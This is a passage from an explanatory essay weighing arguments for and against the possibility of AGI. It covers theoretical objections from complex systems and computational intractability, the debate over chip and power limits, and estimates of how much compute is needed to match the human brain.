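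Human learners face the same shifting world. A nurse who trained before 2019 had never seen a patient with Covid-19, and no theorem guaranteed that her training would carry over. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, makes this one of his main objections in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a review of the book. He argues that people act on incomplete models of a complex world and manage fairly well, so a machine might too.

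Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But they describe themselves as strict materialists, so on their view the brain must do this by physical means. Natural selection in past environments and a person's own past experience shaped those means. If learning from the past could never prepare a system for new conditions, it would be hard to explain how people cope with them. Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something that brains do and no program could do, and the mathematics of ergodicity is not enough to identify it.

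### The reply from physics

Defenders of AGI sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a neural network with a single hidden layer can, given enough units, approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, that it applies only to a fixed range of inputs, and that it presupposes a stable function to approximate. The first two points are correct. The third again depends on their claim that human behaviour has no stable pattern to learn.

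A more general reply starts from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can calculate by rote, whereas in 1985 the physicist David Deutsch made a claim about physical systems. He proposed that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any physical system that finite means can realise. Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument from this principle in three steps:

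1. The human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of its parts.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this evolution to any desired precision.

If all three are right, a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and a good enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original.

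Landgrebe and Smith first answer, correctly, that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. The third step also mentions a quantum computer, which Deutsch introduced because an ordinary Turing machine could not satisfy his principle in its strict sense. An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum computer's results, but by known methods this may take exponentially longer. The principle therefore supports simulation on present digital computers less directly than people who quote it may think.

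Their second answer is that simulation requires a description of the brain that nobody can obtain. It would have to include the Hamiltonian and the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as details of the environment the brain exchanges energy and information with. Storing one byte per particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte disks, and a full quantum state could require vastly more. This is a convincing objection to building AGI by copying a brain particle by particle.

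It also changes the kind of impossibility being claimed. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once someone knows them. They say simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they believe, the models it requires are unobtainable in practice. Their conclusion still covers every digital computer, because each would need a model. But the obstacle is the limit on what people can find out and write down. A discovery could remove that limit, whereas none could produce an ordinary program that decides, for every program, whether it will halt.

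The third answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it could not forecast an open environment. Real brains cannot forecast one either. A perfect copy of an accountant's brain, given the same sights and sounds, would handle next year's tax law exactly as well as the accountant, and human-level performance requires no more than that.

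The book also argues that approximations of a complex system diverge exponentially from the system itself. This divergence matters much less for building a competent worker than for predicting what a particular person will say on a given day, since two competent accountants also think different thoughts from one moment to the next.

### Whether a machine has to copy a brain

Landgrebe and Smith's fourth premise is that general intelligence requires an adequate model of the whole human system. Rapaport thinks this misunderstands the aim of AI research. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine gives the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from emulation, in which it also goes through the same internal steps. A machine that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer would meet the economic definition of AGI for that part of the work, even if nothing inside it resembled a lawyer's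 brain.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that some behaviour depends on the whole organism. They argue that free conversation does, because each exchange creates a new context and changes what the speakers intend. They also point to neurological and psychiatric illness, where even partial malfunctions impair the brain. This is evidence about how brains produce intelligence, but it does not show that every system with the same abilities must produce them in the same way.

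Rapaport's second complaint is about the standard of success that Landgrebe and Smith apply. When they discuss self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport would instead compare the cars with human drivers and judge them by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some accidents are of a new kind. AGI means matching or exceeding people, who also miss puns and misjudge emergencies. Rapaport adds that a partial model may be an advantage, because a creature that attended to every detail of its surroundings could not act in time.

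Rapaport then separates two meanings of "cannot": a weaker one, that no known mathematics can model complex systems well enough, and a stronger one, that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger and compare it with Turing's proof about halting programs, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the weaker. They review many existing methods and explain why each falls short. They argue against future methods on the grounds that a solution would require a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

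The 2026 paper does not supply the missing proof. It states a belief that the human mind cannot create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, even with the help of learning algorithms. The long record of failure to model turbulence and other complex phenomena gives this belief some support. But predicting that a problem will stay unsolved does not prove that it has no solution, and engineers have built useful machines without exact models of how those machines work.

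Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman offer a similar argument from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Organisms notice affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer them. A brick can serve as a doorstop, a weapon or a bookend, and no one can list all its possible uses in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that an algorithm works within a predefined set of possibilities, so it cannot recognise truly new uses as an organism can.

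This is plausible for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of actions, but less persuasive for a program that produces language. Although the alphabet is fixed, the sentences that can be written with it include a description of every use of a brick that can be put into words, even uses nobody has thought of. Roli and his co-authors could answer that describing a use is easier than recognising its value, since an organism has needs and a program does not. That difference is real, but it does not show that a program working towards a goal set by a person would fail to find new ways to reach it.

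### Whether human behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, but dispute that engineers can reproduce it in practice. They say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI systems made in the short run are "at best decoys".

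A problem is intractable, roughly, if the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of their size. The time needed to test a logical formula with a truth table grows this fast. With 100 variables, the table has about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion billion rows a second would take about 40,000 years.

The argument has four steps:

1. To learn human-like behaviour, a machine must use examples of situations and people's responses to find a program that responds acceptably more often than chance.
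2. Any fast method that could do this could also solve another problem quickly, called Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, on standard assumptions in computer science.
4. So no fast method can learn human-like behaviour from data.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the learning problem precisely. The learner receives a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D. It must find a description, at most K symbols long, of an algorithm A such that

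Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation of size n, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that would be acceptable in s. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. For example, if 5 of 100 possible replies would be acceptable, guessing works 5 per cent of the time. The learner has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations grow, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The probability that it does so on a given attempt may also shrink, within the same kind of limit.

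The claimed result is striking because these requirements are so low. If a machine could not learn to do even slightly better than chance, it could not reach human-level performance.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, each sample pairs a string of bits with a single answer, 0 or 1. The problem guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts the answer every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a family of such problems is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also yield fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

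The proof connects the two problems by treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour. If a fast learning method existed, one could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program was right 51 per cent of the time, a few tens of thousands of new samples would be enough to distinguish it from a coin toss, and one would conclude that a perfect predictor exists. If repeated attempts produced nothing better than chance, one would conclude that there is none. This procedure would solve the hard problem quickly, so on the standard assumptions no fast learning method can exist.

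The proof requires the learner to succeed on any distribution from which a fast program can generate samples. Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, objects that the proof first uses D to mean the distribution of human situations and behaviour, and then to mean any distribution of this wider kind. A machine might learn from the first and fail on some of the others. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns a text into a scrambled string that is quick to calculate but nearly impossible to reverse. A fast program can generate endless examples, but no practical learner could use them to recover the original texts from their strings. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

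Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, speakers mostly form recognisable sentences, and photographs contain edges and objects. A learner that would fail on arbitrary data can still use this structure.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. The mathematics stays the same when the task is recognising the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, rather than behaving like a human. The proof would therefore show that no machine could learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would apply equally to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which hardly requires learning.

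The theorem may still be right about the general problem. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website for language scholars, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Working systems are built with such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet are built to detect the same small pattern anywhere in a picture. Researchers call this kind of built-in tendency an inductive bias, and it helps with photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

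A defender of the proof could point out that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so records of human behaviour must contain some very hard problems. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and usually write down intermediate steps. Learning may be much easier if the training data includes those steps. The data may also include the algorithm's code. If the defender removes both and keeps only examples that nobody could learn from, they still have to show that ordinary competence depends on learning those examples.

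Van Rooij and her colleagues also describe their result as a reliable lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because they give their imaginary engineer better conditions than any company has. Guerzhoy replies that their version of the task is easier in some ways but possibly harder in another, because it requires success on arbitrary distributions. Without a proof that learning from human data is at least as hard as their version, the result does not establish a lower limit.

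He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved it either. His objection, which appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the original paper, leaves the question open. To settle it in the sceptics' favour, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then prove that learning that particular distribution is hard. Even that proof might not establish a practical limit, because intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, while people handle situations of limited size.

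In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suggests why learning may succeed even when the data can't be described exactly. He points out that training data can come from processes more complex than any distribution a model can compute, but the model can still use probabilities that it can compute. For example, a model that can't work out which word a speaker will choose can still assign reasonable odds to several. The same idea applies to Landgrebe and Smith's complex systems, though neither good odds nor Fortnow's theory guarantees good decisions.

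Guerzhoy also argues against the broadest version of the claim, that creating human-level systems of any sort is intractable. Physical processes on Earth created people. If that task was intractable, then either people arose through exponentially unlikely luck, or problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy. He finds the second less far-fetched. A simpler conclusion is that the task was not intractable. But this argument does not show that a machine could learn to be human-like from records of human behaviour, because evolution did not rely on such records.

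### What each argument would leave possible

Even if all three arguments were sound, they would rule out different machines.

| Argument | What it would rule out | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose, from Gödel's theorem | A digital computer with all the abilities of an ideal mathematician | Digital systems for any work that does not need the special insight; general intelligence in a machine that uses non-computable physics |
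| Landgrebe and Smith, from complex systems | Any computer program that matches people in open-ended situations | Narrow systems, and language models whose output people check |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, from intractability | Feasible learning of human-like behaviour in general from examples | Learning in narrow fields with useful structure; on the theorem alone, human-level programs made in some other way |

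If the Gödel argument ruled out only the ability to recognise unprovable statements about numbers, machines could still do most economically valuable work, because hardly any jobs require that ability. Penrose thought that mathematical insight was one sign of a more general capacity for understanding. If he was right, the limit could also affect the work of lawyers and nurses, but Gödel's theorem itself provides no evidence for this broader claim.

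Landgrebe and Smith's limit would affect more jobs, since negotiators, teachers and managers all deal with open-ended conversation. But they still expect machines to take over a lot of work. Rapaport quotes them as saying in their book that the great challenge is "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised". In the 2026 paper they call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Someone who accepts their whole argument could therefore expect one engineer with such a model to do the work of several, and still expect the company to need that engineer.

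Van Rooij and her colleagues' theorem would leave the most room for AGI if it applied to human behaviour, because it concerns only one route. It does not rule out a program that engineers design by hand, or one that combines learning with rules and knowledge they supply. Van Rooij and her colleagues draw a broader conclusion, which would exclude those programs too. On the narrower reading, their argument belongs with the doubts about present learning methods. Guerzhoy found that this was also true of a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments that had seemed to concern what computers can do at all.

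## Whether present chips and power supplies are enough

Even if a digital computer can be generally intelligent, it must still be possible to build one that is fast enough and pay for its electricity. Tim Dettmers argues that chips have almost stopped improving and that further progress in AI will soon become unaffordable. Dan Fu, who leads the low-level GPU software team at the computing company Together AI, replies that companies use only a small part of the capacity they have already bought. Neither objects to digital computation itself, and much of what they say can be checked against figures on chips, data centres and power.

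### Dettmers's argument from physical limits

Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. In December 2025 Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay whose argument has four steps:

1. Moving data costs more than doing arithmetic on it, and the gap widens as transistors shrink.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once.
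3. Each equal improvement in a system takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took.
4. Better GPUs used to offset that growth in cost and no longer do, so scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Chips illustrate the first step. A processor has small stores of data, called caches, close to its arithmetic units and larger ones further away. The larger caches use the same technology but are slower because signals travel further. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but data movement only slightly more efficient, so memory now fills most of a chip's area. Dettmers says that a company could easily build a chip that performs 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but its memory could not supply data fast enough.

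He also says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a plain wire, because the wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. But engineers add amplifiers along long wires, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to distance, which is slower than he suggests.

The features in the second step include Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. They also include shorter number formats. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one and needs a smaller circuit to multiply it. Manufacturers have since moved to 8 bits and then to 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and two bits could represent only four. Dettmers, whose research compared such formats, thinks any further change will save memory but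 reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects some improvement from faster memory and cheaper packaging, and thinks gains from arranging chips better in racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers's third step matches the scaling laws, under which each further small cut in a model's error can take ten times as much compute. He sees the same pattern in research, where most new ideas refine older ones, and he cites particle physics as a field whose experiments cost more and reveal less. He does not expect a better design to overcome these diminishing returns, because he considers the transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, close to the physical optimum.

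If a dollar buys 50% more compute each year, a developer with a fixed budget can afford ten times as much compute after about six years. If a dollar always buys the same amount, the developer must spend ten times as much as it does now for the first cut in error and a hundred times as much for the second, so scaling has to end at some point. Whether it ends before AGI is reached depends on how many tenfold increases in compute AGI requires, which Dettmers does not estimate.

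His conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have a limited effect because data from the physical world is expensive to collect and because factories have already automated the tasks that are profitable to automate. Those reasons have little to do with GPUs. He still sees wide use for present models. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text, and that a model had generated over 95 per cent of his essay's text from his dictation.

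### Fu's reply

Fu answered a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his main point is that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20 per cent of their chips' maximum arithmetic speed. During inference, when companies run finished models for users, the share is often below 10 per cent. Fu thinks designing software and hardware together could recover much of the unused speed.

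Meta's figures for one Llama 4 model support the 20 per cent estimate. Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second on each chip, and Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, calculated that this was a fifth of the chip's maximum with 8-bit numbers. The maximum with 16-bit numbers is half as high, so the same speed is about 40 per cent of it. Some of the unused capacity therefore exists only because shorter numbers raised the theoretical maximum. This would be an example of Dettmers's first step if the rest of the system couldn't supply data fast enough to benefit from the shorter numbers.

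Memory explains even more of the low figure for inference. A model with 100 billion parameters, limited by memory speed, may produce only 20 tokens a second for one user. Each token takes about 200 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), so the chip performs 4 trillion a second, or 0.4 per cent of a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chip would reach its maximum if it served about 250 users each time it read the parameters from memory, except that every conversation adds its own data to fetch. Better software can therefore recover only some of the capacity that Fu counts as unused.

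Raising chip utilisation from 20 to 50 per cent would multiply the useful compute in a training run by 2.5, and even perfect utilisation would multiply it by only five. A company can make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, is more hopeful. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that fitting models, software and chips to one another can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He points out that DeepSeek designed parts of its model for one generation of Nvidia chips. But a hundredfold gain would take almost seven doublings, and he is describing potential rather than a measured result.

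Fu also points out that companies had trained the models of late 2025 on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet affected what users saw. A plateau in those models would therefore not have shown that the newest chips had stopped helping.

In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two men agreed that AI agents were already useful. Fu said agents could even help write GPU kernels, the small programs that control a chip's arithmetic. He regards writing these kernels as some of the hardest work in programming.

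### Chips and data centres since the prediction

Dettmers's claim about chips has held up less well than his claim about costs. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

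Part of this gain must come from features on Dettmers's list, since the P100 came out before Tensor Cores. Shorter numbers probably explain less of it, because Epoch AI counts bit-operations, so an operation on a 4-bit number counts a quarter as much as one on a 16-bit number.

Another series, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), uses the peak speed of GPUs on 32-bit numbers and leaves out shorter ones. Ponce, in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, charted Epoch AI's data and found that the best performance available per dollar rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2022, most steeply after 2017. However, the GPU with the best performance per dollar in 2022 was a video game card, and the series includes only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

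Dettmers could still reply that all these figures measure peak arithmetic, which he considers the easy part of computing. A fairer test would track memory speed per dollar. John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford University, shares the concern about memory. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), he notes that running many operations at once hides the delay in reaching memory but not its limited bandwidth. He adds that the time between generations of chip technology is growing, and that demand for compute grows fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs.

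Companies have made up the difference by buying more chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Google had the largest that month, equivalent to 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle was the largest in June 2025, equivalent to 300,000. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if a dollar buys only 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending on the largest site has to more than double annually. Dettmers is therefore right that scaling now depends mainly on growing budgets, though better chips still contribute.

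The published training runs lag behind these sites, as Fu said they would. The largest in *Power & grid demand*, a compilation of Epoch AI's data, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Computing hardware equivalent to 300,000 H100s, each working at 20 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could complete that run in a little over three months. Developers may have done larger runs without publishing figures. Newer models do not always use more training compute. The same compilation lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at about a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

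Dettmers forecast that scaling would last one or two more years, ending between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But it doesn't yet look right, because data centres were still growing in autumn 2026 and some industry leaders had just concluded from GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived.

### How much compute a brain needs

Growth in compute is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much AGI requires. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Joseph Carlsmith used it as a benchmark in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, he estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software.

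The brain may use more computation than its tasks require. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, likens estimating the required computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to span the river, but a better design might use fewer.

Carlsmith relies most on a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. When a nerve cell fires, it sends a signal through its synapses to other cells, and each signal slightly changes how likely the next cell is to fire. He multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals cross them and by the arithmetic needed to represent each crossing:

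The computing power needed to match the human brain can be estimated by multiplying its number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the signals each handles per second (0.1 to 1) and the floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to reproduce each signal's effect (1 to 100). This gives a range of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain's learning also fits in the same range, and that its other kinds of chemical signals would not add much because most are slower, less precise or rarer.

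A second method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do, then scales up the computing power to cover the whole brain. One image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at ten pictures a second. Carlsmith supposes that matching human accuracy would take a hundred times as much, and that such recognition uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, though he calls the assumptions behind these figures "very made-up".

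The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, shows why the estimates differ so much. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for the same tissue, at least ten thousand times as many. Scaling up adds more uncertainty, since the whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, cells, synapses or energy use. The resulting estimates for the brain are 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second from Moravec's figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the networks.

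A third method compares communication in the brain and in computers. AI Impacts estimated how often signals cross connections in the brain and compared this rate with that of supercomputers. The comparison suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, though Carlsmith did not check the estimate in detail. His fourth method uses the brain's energy use to set an upper limit.

Most of the disagreement is over which biological details affect behaviour. If each neuron is a simple switch with weighted inputs, the lower figures are plausible. One detailed model that imitates a single neuron with a deep neural network would imply about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the brain, or some ten billion for each neuron. Neuroscientists cannot yet measure all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so they can't say how much of that detail matters. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*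 since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that experts have no consensus, and that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures.

### From FLOP to chips and watts

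These estimates imply very different machines. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 700 watts, roughly like an H100. Suppose also that it costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and that electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025.

| FLOP per second for one brain | Chips | Power | Cost per hour | Brains that all chips sold through 2025 could match |
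|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts | $0.75 | 20 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $75 | 200,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts | $750,000 | 20 |

A brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that matched one would undercut almost any worker in a rich country if it cost 75 cents an hour. At $75 an hour, it would compete with lawyers but not with cleaners. It could then meet a definition of AGI based on ability without counting as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to be cheaper than people. At $750,000 an hour, it would be only a scientific curiosity. The table assumes that each chip is fully used, so every cost would be five times as high at 20 per cent utilisation.

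Existing chips could also be good enough to run AGI but too few to replace much human labour. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a world in which each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it. In that world, all the chips sold through 2025 could run about 2,000 robots.

FLOP figures also leave out memory, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even if one H100 could do the brain's arithmetic, storing its synapses would take 1,250. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. But an AI system doesn't have to copy each synapse and may need far fewer stored numbers.

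The figures also don't cover training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about a billion times as much compute to train as it takes to classify one picture. The world may therefore have enough chips to run an AGI long before anyone can train one, so forecasters who use brain estimates treat training separately.

### Power, chip supply and the limits of silicon

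The largest data centres already draw enough electricity to meet the highest requirement in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November 2026. The next two, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, had about 946 and 824 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

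Present hardware appears able to support one more hundredfold increase in training compute, but not two. A training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation, that would occupy eight million H100s for a year and draw about 5.6 gigawatts, excluding cooling. Another hundredfold increase would take 800 million chips and 560 gigawatts, more than the current demand of about 427 gigawatts across seven American grid operators. More efficient chips, better utilisation or a longer run would reduce these figures. Without them, training would reach Dettmers's physical ceiling after one or two more hundredfold increases at most.

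Companies also have trouble getting enough chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the supply of HBM and advanced packaging (the process that joins memory to processors), not the supply of processors themselves, limited production of AI chips in 2025. The shortage was in the same components from which Dettmers still expects progress, but it isn't a physical limit, since factories can expand. Compute could also become cheaper even if chips stayed the same, because most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which earns a relatively high margin that stronger competition could reduce.

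Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer at that limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second on the brain's 20 watts. Carlsmith calculates that this would allow about 10²¹ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, or about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits that engineers now use.

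An H100 would manage about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second on 20 watts. Landauer's principle therefore allows chips some 350,000 times as efficient, even with present circuit designs. Silicon is unlikely to get close, because transistors need extra energy to keep noise from changing their results, and wires use energy as well. The practical limit on further gains lies somewhere between that figure and almost no improvement, which is Dettmers's view. In theory, a machine that erased very few bits could even go beyond Landauer's limit, though it would need more memory and more steps.

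The same calculation is a reason to doubt the highest estimates of the brain's computing power. A brain that did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP per second on 20 watts would be working at about the limit for a perfect 8-bit computer. Carlsmith does not consider this proof, because neurons might not use anything like digital arithmetic.

### Neuromorphic, analogue and quantum machines

Hardware that imitates the brain is attractive mainly because the brain uses little power, but the size of this advantage depends on which of Carlsmith's estimates is right. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, the brain is 35 times as efficient as a 700-watt chip. At 10¹⁷ it is 3,500 times as efficient, and at 10²¹ it is 35 million times as efficient.

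Neuromorphic chips store the strength of each connection where it is used, which reduces the need to move data. Many also send brief pulses, as neurons do, so inactive parts draw little power. But a large model is hard to fit in on-chip memory, which takes up far more area than separate memory chips do. A commenter under *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* recalls that investors lost money on start-ups that tried to reduce data movement with more on-chip memory. The same person was excited about neuromorphic computing around 2010 and still thought it was about a decade away. This is one person's impression, and better evidence would compare the energy per token that a neuromorphic machine and an equally accurate GPU system use to run a large language model. Energy savings on a small network that fits on one chip would not show that a model spread across dozens of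 chips would save energy too.

Analogue chips use the physical properties of circuits to multiply numbers. A voltage across a component with a set conductance produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of such components can multiply a whole table of numbers at once. However, small variations in the components introduce errors, and converting signals to and from digital form takes energy. If multiplication accounts for 40 per cent of a system's energy use, making it more efficient can save at most 40 per cent.

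Quantum computers have large theoretical advantages on certain tasks, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but no known method gives them a similar advantage in training large language models. Even if one were found, the time needed to load trillions of tokens of ordinary data into a quantum computer could cancel out the gain. AGI would require a quantum computer only if human thought depends on quantum effects that an ordinary computer can't imitate in a reasonable time. Some physicists have suggested that it does, but Carlsmith leaves the possibility out of his estimates.

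If AGI needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, none of these machines is necessary, though a more efficient chip would make it cheaper to run. If it needs 10¹⁷, a tenfold saving in energy and hardware would cut the cost from $75 an hour to $7.50, which would determine whether it could compete for many ordinary jobs. If it needs 10²¹, the same saving would still leave a cost of $75,000 an hour.

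## Whether scaling present learning methods is enough

Better chips help only if the programs running on them can become generally intelligent. AI companies may reach AGI by training larger versions of the models they already have, or those models may lack something that more compute cannot supply. Most researchers who answered the AAAI's question in early 2025 expected scaling not to be enough. Models have since passed several tests that seemed far beyond them, including one from a leading critic of scaling. The two sides now disagree about what those results prove and whether the companies are still using the same method.

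### The case for scaling

Dario Amodei holds a simple version of the view that present methods are enough. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he proposed in 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training, and he returned to the idea on a podcast in February 2026. Scaling laws support this view for next-token prediction, but the view also depends on the assumption that good enough prediction brings understanding. For example, a model can guess many words of a worked physics problem from style alone, but it has to be able to solve the problem to predict the final number reliably.

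Supporters of scaling also count on reinforcement learning to add abilities that the training text doesn't contain. A model can store notes in a file, as a person does, or write a program to do a long calculation, so they don't expect it to keep everything in its parameters.

Proponents of scaling can point to many failures that later models overcame. That record is a good reason to be wary of claims that a particular limitation is permanent, though it cannot show that no permanent limitation exists.

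### Abilities that may be missing

Critics often start with continual learning. Once training ends, a company freezes the model's parameters and serves the same ones to everybody. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at once, but this doesn't change its parameters. An accountant who joins a firm in January has learned by June which clients pay late. A model with frozen parameters has this information only if someone supplies it in notes. Engineers could keep adjusting the parameters as new experience comes in, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

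Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, counts continual learning among the unsolved problems. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he also named memory and inconsistent reasoning. According to the article, assistants lose track of information in long conversations even with large context windows, and a model that solves a hard mathematical problem may then make a basic logical error. Despite these problems, he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025, he had said it could be five to ten years away.

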